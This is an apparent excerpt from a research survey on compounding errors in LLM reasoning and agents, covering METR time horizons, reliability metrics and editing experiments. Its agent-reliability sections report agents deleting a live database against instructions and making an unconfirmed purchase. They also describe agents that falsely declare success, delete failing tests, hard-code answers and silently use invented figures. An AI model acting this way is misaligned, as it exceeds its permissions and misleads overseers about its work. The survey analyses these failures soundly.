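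Vectors also make reasoning shorter. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) found that written reasoning scored close to zero on GSM8K with a limit of 256 steps or fewer, because it usually hit the limit before reaching an answer. Replacing the early reasoning with continuous steps helped most under such limits. With higher limits, written tokens were a more stable record of the work.

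The extra capacity doesn't protect against errors of meaning, and it makes them harder to notice. As *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) explains, a vector can lose some of the task's requirements while the final output still looks plausible. In the returns example, someone could spot the mistake by reading the agent's plan, but they couldn't check a vector by reading it.

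Tomar considers rounding at every token arbitrary and suggests letting the model determine when to round. In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) built VITAL, a system along these lines. They trained it on solutions that kept the most informative 20% of the tokens in each step and replaced the rest with continuous vectors. The trained system determines when to write a token, and it mostly writes numbers and symbols. It withstood added noise better than Coconut. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of arithmetic problems.

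| Model | Coconut | VITAL | All steps written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.8% | 48.5% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.0% | 65.4% | 71.3% |

VITAL closed nearly three quarters of the gap between Coconut and fully written reasoning with the first model, but only a little over a third with the second. The choice of tokens mattered, since writing the least informative ones instead gave Qwen3-1.7B an accuracy of 62.1%, almost the same as with Coconut. Accuracy also generally rose as Zhou and colleagues kept a larger share of the tokens, which meant rounding more often. Rounding may not explain all of the improvement, however, because each written token also gave the model a known target to learn from, which the vectors did not.

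## How accuracy changes over long chains in experiments

Researchers test how accuracy changes over long chains by giving models long sequences of easy steps and checking every step. In some settings, the error rate changes along the chain, one mistake can make the next more likely, or some errors disappear while others stay for good. The simple formula uses a model's accuracy on one step to predict its accuracy over a thousand, and each of its assumptions, including a constant error rate, fails in at least one setting.

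### A running sum with the plan supplied

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and writes the new total. The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without written reasoning.

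All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that drop, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones that started out equally accurate.

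Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy by this measure fell as the runs went on, so the models were getting worse at the individual steps as well as carrying old mistakes forward.

*The Deterministic Horizon* gives a simple formula for a rising error rate. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), the chance of an error at step $d$ is

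$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L},$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the starting rate, $\gamma$ measures how fast attention weakens, and $L$ is the number of steps over which the model can still make good use of its own earlier text. When the error rates are small, the chance of completing $n$ steps without a mistake is then roughly

$$e^{-\epsilon_0 n - \gamma n^2/2L}.$$

The first term in the exponent gives the usual exponential decay, and the second speeds it up. The second term made only a modest difference over the measured range of up to 60 steps.

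Error rates can also rise because the steps themselves get harder. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, had models reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time. They supplied the correct earlier terms at every step, so past mistakes could not interfere. Accuracy on the next term still collapsed as the formula grew. To find that term, a model must first cancel the effect of all the known ones, so step 50 takes far more work than step 5. The collapse disappeared when the models could write and run code.

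### Planting errors in the history

Accuracy in the running-sum task could fall because the text gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any drop in accuracy when all the earlier answers are correct is due to length, and any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises is due to the errors.

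They found both effects. The second, which they call self-conditioning, is that a model makes more errors when its context already contains its own errors. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so size largely solved the problem of length, but it didn't solve self-conditioning. One plausible reason for self-conditioning is that a language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a page of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

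Self-conditioning breaks the assumption of independent errors, but it acts only after a first mistake, so it can't explain why Qwen3-32B makes that mistake so early.

When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason in writing before each answer, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern of errors. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. In models that didn't reason, deleting earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning. Asking those models to check their own answers helped less.

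Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add up more than about six words at once. The table shows the largest number of words that four reasoning models from 2025 could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last column gives the constant error rate per word that would produce 80% accuracy.

| Model | Words in one turn | Equivalent error rate |
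|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

A model can add numbers in any order and combine subtotals, so these are not quite chains of 2,176 or 432 dependent steps. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest tasks that a model would have to do in sequence.

### Wrong values that stay wrong

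*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) later tracked the effects of a single planted error. The experiment gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one at a time, again without written reasoning. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had seen so far, copy a code in capitals, and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

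Accuracy changed differently across these parts of the task, which a single error rate would have hidden. In 8,000 steps over 20 runs, the model never got the count wrong. It made errors in the code or the sum at about 0.4% to 0.5% of steps, with no clear trend. Its error rate on duplicates rose from 0.19% in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. Some of that rise comes from the design, since repeats from 300 steps back can only occur late in a run. The model was no more likely to miss repeats from 5 or 40 steps back late in a run than early on. However, in the second half it also began to report new codes as duplicates, which it had almost never done in the first.

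In a second set of 20 runs, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's answers at about step 100. In every run, the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still off by 10 about 20 steps later. When a line with the correct count preceded each new message, all 20 runs returned to the correct number within two steps, usually after one. In the two-state chain, the chance of recovery rose from about zero to nearly one. The correction came from a program that already had the correct count, so the experiment doesn't show how a system without such a program would find it.

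The count was also easy to disrupt. When a block of irrelevant text came before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, though the model's arithmetic hardly changed. After the count went wrong, it rarely became correct again.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b work through MD5, a chain in which recovery from an error is practically impossible. MD5 turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint through 64 rounds of scrambling, and one wrong bit along the way ruins the result. Ordinary programs did all the arithmetic, so the model only had to call them in the right order and carry four large numbers from each call to the next, for 196 calls.

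On the provider where this worked, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those (62%) were correct. The simple formula predicts only 14% at 99% step accuracy, and reaching 62% requires about 99.75%. But another 71 runs there never produced a fingerprint. Some were development runs that Pai and Xian had stopped, while others looped or ended early. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the success rate to 20%.

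The most common new mistake was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round, so every later call received corrupted values. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47. Independent errors would almost never produce the same gap seven times, so this fault seems to come from something the runs had in common.

Pai and Xian also found that success collapsed when the software removed the model's reasoning from earlier turns. Sinha and colleagues' models benefited from losing part of their history, but on a different kind of task. A running sum can be recomputed from the list of words, while the MD5 procedure requires the model to keep its place among 196 calls. Old text can cause errors, but it may also be the only record of the model's progress.

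### Models from late 2026

Newer models still lose accuracy on long chains when they work unaided. *When Context Changes* (September 2026) gave frontier reasoning models a complete log of operations and the rules for applying them. Some operations, such as aborted ones, did not count. The models had to work out the current state without tools. They failed on full histories but did much better when the prompt included a snapshot of the current state, which served the same purpose as Serval's reminder.

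*ExeWorldBench* (October 2026) tested models on writing programs that simulate 3D scenes, in which each stage has to set off the next. Scores fell as the number of stages grew. GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.1 running inside the coding tool Claude Code, scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage scenes as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. Scenes with more stages are also more complicated to design, so these scores reflect planning as well as execution, unlike scores on the running sum.

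### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks the shortest solution has $2^N - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 4,095 for twelve.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asked reasoning models from early 2025 to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger puzzles. Near that point they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues called the drop in accuracy a collapse and took these results as evidence of a basic limit on the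 models' reasoning.

Critics objected that the test measured how much a model can write. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which models wrote a program that prints the solution to a 15-disk puzzle, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. If output limits caused the collapse, failures should begin where the list of moves no longer fits. At about ten tokens per move, a twelve-disk solution takes some 41,000 of the 64,000 tokens allowed, and the prompt also told models to write out full lists of moves while reasoning, so the limit could well matter at that size. An eight-disk solution takes about 2,600 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move in eight-disk puzzles came at around move 40 of 255. They have since dropped the puzzles with more than twelve disks.

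Another objection concerned a second puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, so no model could have succeeded. Shojaee and colleagues now use only smaller versions. The models mostly failed even on the three-pair version, which takes 11 moves.

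Sinha and colleagues argued instead that the models in the Hanoi experiments knew the method, since they followed it correctly for dozens of moves, and then slipped while carrying it out. If so, supplying the method should not help, whereas it should help a model that can't find the method itself. Shojaee and colleagues had already tried this, and it made no difference. They took the result as further evidence against the models' reasoning, but accumulated slips explain it at least as well. The 15-disk programs also show that the models knew the method, although they may have memorized such a well-known program. Supplying the method also made no difference in Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle.

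However, the errors must have grown with length, as in Raju and Netrapalli's formula, because accuracy stayed level and then dropped steeply. At a constant error rate per move, a model that solves 95% of five-disk puzzles would solve about 66% of eight-disk ones. Random choice of tokens didn't cause the failures, since DeepSeek R1 failed at eight disks with the temperature at zero but solved 18% of those puzzles with normal sampling.

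One of the Hanoi results fits neither explanation well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. If every move had the same chance of error, the number of disks wouldn't affect when the first mistake comes. The shorter reasoning on large puzzles may partly explain this. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a suggestion that models in some way recognized that they couldn't finish and reduced their effort.

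Accumulated slips also don't explain River Crossing, where Claude went wrong after about four moves, too few for small errors to build up. The model had probably failed to find a solution, perhaps because it had seen few examples of the puzzle in training, as Shojaee and colleagues suggest.

### Rewriting the same document

Repeatedly editing one file with a model is similar to copying a tape from the previous copy. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models this way in April 2026, using real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, music notation and computer code. A model was told to transform a document, for example by splitting a ledger into one file per type of expense, and then to reverse the change. A perfect model would return the original. The table shows how much of the content remained, according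 to a scoring program written for each field.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |

The loss slowed but didn't stop. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in its first round trip and 0.6 in its tenth. It was the strongest of four models in a longer test of 50 round trips, but it fell below 60%. If it had kept losing 5.7% of the remaining content each time, it would have had 56% left after ten round trips and 5% after fifty.

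Differences between documents probably explain much of the slowdown. 17 of the 19 models lost almost nothing in Python code, but the models did serious damage in most other fields. Easy documents therefore keep the average up long after the hard ones have deteriorated. Repeating the same few edits in each test may also have contributed to the slowdown, since an edit can't destroy a detail that is already gone.

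For the stronger models, over 80% of the loss came from single round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points, while other round trips left the document almost intact. About 14% of GPT-5.4's runs had such a drop in the first round trip, and 55% had at least one by the tenth. If every run had faced the same 14% risk in each round trip, 78% would have had one by then.

Each edit took place in a new session, so the model wasn't told which text came from its earlier answers. Damage could pass from one edit to the next only through the document, and the model no longer had the original to check it against. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest more often altered it. Alterations are harder to notice because, for example, a wrong amount in a ledger looks like any other amount.

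When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools to read and write files and run code, the models scored an average of 6 points lower than without tools. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% with tools and 71.5% without. With tools, the models took in two to five times as much text, and they often changed files by writing them out again in full when they could have used a program. Larger documents and irrelevant files in the context also increased the damage. Without the irrelevant files, GPT-5.4 kept 77.8% after 20 edits.

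The tools were basic, however. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, posted in May 2026, says that the setup doesn't represent products built for particular kinds of work. Such products can check each edit before making the next, while the benchmark measures what happens without those checks.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with translation in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translated short English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one chain through Thai, the original text reported that a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a car worth £50,000. In the version after ten rounds, a bus was fined $50,000, and after 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation. Every version was a grammatical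 sentence, so the errors were in meaning.

The intermediate language made a large difference. On news articles, Llama's factual accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points per round through French and 1.8 through Thai. At 1.8 points per round, the total loss over 100 rounds would exceed 100 points, so most of the Thai loss must have come early. Early loss is also clear in a chain that mixed both models and passed through four languages in each round. Only 5.4% of the facts were still correct after ten rounds. The loss then levelled off because so few correct facts remained, with 4% still correct after a hundred rounds.

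Llama's translations through French levelled off for a better reason when the temperature was close to zero. Factual accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, presumably because the model had reached wording that it could translate into French and back with hardly any change. Like a restored signal, the text stopped drifting, but it kept the mistakes from the first two rounds.

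## What compounding error means for autonomous agents

An agent acts on the outside world as well as writing text. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. The agent misspells a column name in its script, the database returns an error message, and the agent corrects the spelling. The new script produces no error message, but it skips every customer who has no postcode. The agent writes "all records moved" in its notes and deletes the old database. The next day another session reads the notes and starts sending invoices.

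The error message exposed the spelling mistake, which a model that only writes text might have carried forward. The missing customers triggered no error message, and the agent recorded its unchecked belief in notes that later sessions treat as fact. Deleting the old database then removed the only copy that could have been used to correct the error. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), lists real cases of actions with lasting effects. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

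Feedback, memory and actions with lasting effects all affect how far an error spreads, so researchers can't calculate an agent's success on long tasks from its accuracy on single tokens and have to measure it on whole tasks.

### Measuring agents by the length of human tasks

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human task length at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time.

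METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time and $H$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success has the form

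$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions, so a minute of human time doesn't correspond to a fixed number of steps. A long task must also be a single connected piece of work, so METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

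*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the measure and reported a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, mainly because agents had become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. In terms of the two-state chain, agents were leaving the correct course less often and returning to it more often.

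By early 2026, the longest time horizons had become too long for METR's tasks to measure well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally. METR (2026) enlarged its test suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

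Time horizons are much shorter when a higher success rate is required. METR's figures for GPT-5 are 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread (tdo, 2025). For Opus 4.6, METR's first estimates in February 2026 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 14. METR has since corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, March 2026).

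The size of this gap is uncertain too. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) explains that its curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the estimated 80% horizon can fall even though the agent does no worse on short tasks.

The human times are another source of doubt. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence for how fast agents improve than for how long a task to give them.

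### Ord's half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler description of METR's results. An agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/H}.$$

An agent with a two-hour half-life completes half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks. This is the formula $(1-e)^n$ again, with each minute of human work as a step. Ord took the good fit as a hint that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

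The proposal has severe consequences for anyone who needs high reliability. Solving $2^{-t/H} = 0.99$ gives

$$t = \frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.5}\,H \approx \frac{H}{69}.$$

An agent with a 12-hour half-life would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes. If horizons keep doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches today's 50% horizon after about six doublings, or three and a half years.

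METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If 1% of the tasks have a broken scoring program that rejects every answer, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%.

### Whether the failure rate falls

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients survive, which can be written as

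$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/H)^k}.$$

With $k = 1$, this is Ord's original formula. The failure rate falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton found that $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6. Newer models had longer horizons but about the same $k$. For the human professionals in METR's data, $k$ was about 0.37.

The table applies these values to a worker with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

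| Curve | Longest task at 80% success | Longest task at 99% success | Success on a 120-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate ($k = 1$) | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 0.1% |
| Typical agent ($k = 0.6$) | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 6% |
| Human ($k = 0.37$) | 34 minutes | half a second | 20% |

A falling failure rate improves the outlook for very long tasks but worsens it for short ones. The last row suggests that the curve can't be trusted at high success rates, since skilled professionals can surely do more than half a second of work with 99% reliability. Hamilton also found that METR's type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve. Their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20, and the data aren't enough to determine which is right. Ord concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain".

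The term "failure rate" can also mislead here. METR records whether an agent completes a task, and Hamilton's analysis compares tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't track when an agent goes wrong within a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent fails at 1% per human minute on half of its tasks and at 0.1% on the others. The average rate starts at 0.55%. After 300 minutes, nearly all the tasks the agent hasn't failed are of the easier kind, so the average rate has fallen to 0.16%, even though the rate on each kind of task has stayed the same.

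METR's results for GPT-5 show that its success rate varies widely even among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, it would be expected to succeed six times out of six on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

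Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from the constant rate. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian estimated how difficult tasks of each length are for AI without assuming a straight-line relationship. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steadily. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Ord's original formula instead implies a clear drop in success between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, from 99% to 84% for an agent with a two-hour half-life.

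Together, these results weaken the case that agents fail because small errors accumulate at a steady rate. Task length still matters, but so does whether an agent can do a particular kind of task at all.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Users who run an agent repeatedly need to know whether its failures are random. Researchers report two figures for this. The first, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts, independently each time, then

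$$\text{pass@8} = 1 - 0.1^8 \approx 99.999999\%, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum 8} = 0.9^8 \approx 43\%.$$

Another agent might also average 90%, but solve the same nine tasks in ten every time and always fail the tenth. Both of its figures are 90%, however many attempts it makes. A company that handles refunds would probably prefer this agent, because staff can learn which requests to keep away from it. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs would prefer the agent whose failures are random, because one correct proof is enough and the program can discard the wrong ones.

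Benchmarks that report average accuracy give both agents the same score. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University therefore set out to measure reliability separately. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and cost about the same |
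| Robustness | Whether success survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm it does when it breaks them |

The study tested 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require an assistant to search the web and work with files, and τ-bench has an agent handle simulated airline customers. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The overall reliability score excludes safety because an average would hide a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1%.

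According to Princeton University's *Key Findings*, from the team's continuing leaderboard, reliability rose moderately on structured tasks and barely at all on open-ended ones. All the models were much more likely to succeed at least once in k attempts (pass@k) than in all k (pass^k). Most handled technical faults well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely, so a request to "end my plan" might fail where "cancel my subscription" works. Recent models broke rules less often, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violations.

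Part of the slow improvement comes from how the metrics work. If an agent succeeds on task $t$ with frequency $\hat p_t$, outcome consistency over $T$ tasks is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2.$$

An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect consistency score of 1. If a better model succeeds on half of its attempts, the score drops to 0, and at 90% success it is still only 0.64. New abilities can therefore temporarily lower measured consistency even though the model has improved. This may also help explain why smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones. The gap between pass@k and pass^k is stronger evidence of unreliability because it directly compares what an agent can do with what it does every time.

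Predictability matters most for supervision. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor choose which results to check. It lacks discrimination, the leaderboard's term for the ability to separate likely successes from likely failures. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has not, and in some cases it has got worse.

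### Long tasks in late 2026

One success on a very long task is weak evidence of reliability. Suppose an agent finds a flaw in an encryption scheme, a job that would take a person 60 hours. Under Ord's original formula, an agent with a 12-hour half-life would manage this only about 3% of the time. A single published success isn't enough to refute the formula, because readers don't know how many other long runs found nothing, and because a search can recover from dead ends in a way that much other work can't.

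OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such data contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. In another comparison, he puts the extrapolated horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September and OpenAI's at about 12 minutes, or 1/133 as long.

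The gap is probably real, but its stated size is doubtful. Naam's long horizons were reconstructed from a general index of AI capabilities, and they go well beyond the 16 hours that METR considers measurable. The two sides of the comparison may also measure task length differently. METR's times come from people with little background on the task, such as a new hire or a freelancer. A researcher who already knows the code might do the same work in a fraction of the time, so a task that takes two hours at OpenAI could count as a much longer one for METR.

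Naam's figures are also hard to explain by compounding alone. If failures came at a constant rate, an agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would complete about 4% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of its two-to-four-hour tasks. Something must cause many failures on short tasks without causing proportionally more on long ones. Unclear requests and missing background knowledge are plausible causes, because they can make an agent fail at the start of a task of any length.

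Judgment seems to be another weak point. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't find the upper limit of its abilities. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

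METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models design new tests for AI systems. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a separate trial in which six models were given real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

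An agent can carry out every step correctly and still spend a week on a bad research question or the wrong measure of success. This kind of mistake differs from the slips that LeCun's formula describes. Lower error rates per step wouldn't fix it, and few automatic checks would detect it.

### Silent errors

An error does more damage if nobody knows about it. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (October 2026), the software trainer Jason Gorman calls it "silent failing" when a coding agent declares success on a task it has failed and then builds on the result. Agents sometimes also hide the failure by deleting tests that fail or writing the expected answer directly into the program.

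Errors that go unnoticed can waste much more work than errors that are caught at once. Suppose an agent makes an error at 2% of the steps in a 100-step task, and each step builds on all the earlier ones. Three quarters of the errors produce a message immediately, and each takes two extra steps to fix, which adds about 3 steps per task. The other quarter stay hidden until the end, and each spoils all the work that follows it. On average, these hidden errors spoil about 22 of the 100 steps per task, and someone still has to find where the first one occurred.

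Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, builds detection into the reliability of a step. If $C$ is the chance that the model makes no error and $P$ is the chance that a check catches and corrects an error before it spreads, the reliability of the step is

$$R = 1-(1-C)(1-P).$$

With $C$ at 95% and $P$ at 80%, a step is 99% reliable. If better checks raise $P$ to 98%, reliability rises to 99.9% with the same model. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without a failure is still only 37%. Gorman argues that checks this good may cost more than the longer run is worth, and he expects that keeping a person involved will be the most economical arrangement.

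That is a reasonable guess for software whose users can't tolerate faults. Gorman goes further and suggests that this kind of technology may never work reliably on its own for long periods, but his evidence doesn't establish that. He cites experiments in which agents built a web browser and a C compiler that didn't work properly. These show that agents and their owners can overestimate a result, but they don't rule out better detection.

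Silent errors don't automatically become rarer as models improve. An agent can't warn anyone about its failures if it can't tell them from its successes. Discrimination, the ability to tell them apart, is one of the abilities that have stagnated on Princeton University's leaderboard.

An agent can also fail to report an obstacle, which removes the feedback that lets people correct it. If the agent reports that it couldn't find last year's sales file, its user can supply the file in a minute. If it uses an estimate instead and doesn't say so, the estimate goes into a forecast, which may go into a budget. A report with an invented figure can look more complete than one where the figure is marked as missing, so a hurried reader may even prefer it.

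### Errors in teams of agents

Developers often divide a long job among several agents. Suppose ten agents each write one part of a program, each part is right 95% of the time, and the program needs all ten. If errors are independent, the program works about 60% of the time and fails about eight times as often as any one part. A single agent that wrote all ten parts with the same accuracy would fail just as often, so dividing the work doesn't by itself create errors.

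Handing work from one agent to another can create errors. If 2% of the instructions passed to the ten agents lose an essential requirement, the chance that the program works drops from 60% to 49%. An agent that receives such an instruction can't notice the loss unless it also sees the original request. Damage accumulated for the same reason in Laban and colleagues' editing experiment.

A reviewer can contain many of these errors. If another agent finds and repairs 80% of the faulty parts before joining them, each part is right 99% of the time. If the handovers add no errors, the program then works about 90% of the time.

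Reviewers miss an error when they share it. In the online shop example, suppose three agents work from the plan that wrongly counts the 30 days from the order date instead of delivery. One builds the returns page, another writes the customer emails, and a third writes the tests. Every test passes, and the page, emails and tests all agree, but this isn't evidence that the date is right because all three agents took it from the same sentence. A reviewer who reads only the plan will approve the mistake, but checking the shop's original policy can reveal it.

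## Splitting work into small steps and voting on each

A program can try to stop an error before the next step builds on it by dividing a task into small steps, running a model several times on each step, and passing on the most common answer. This resembles von Neumann's majority vote, with repeated model calls in place of duplicate circuits.

Splitting a task does not correct errors by itself. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that the inputs to a vote in a noisy circuit are copies of the same result. Agents that split a task each do a different part, so no part can serve as a backup for another.

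### What splitting does without voting

If a model has the same chance of error at every step, splitting one run of 100 steps into ten runs of 10 leaves just as many chances to fail. Splitting helps when the error rate grows with the length of the run, as Wanda Hou, Yi-Zhuang You and colleagues found for repetitive tasks in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. Accuracy stayed high up to some length and then collapsed, a pattern they call an accuracy cliff.

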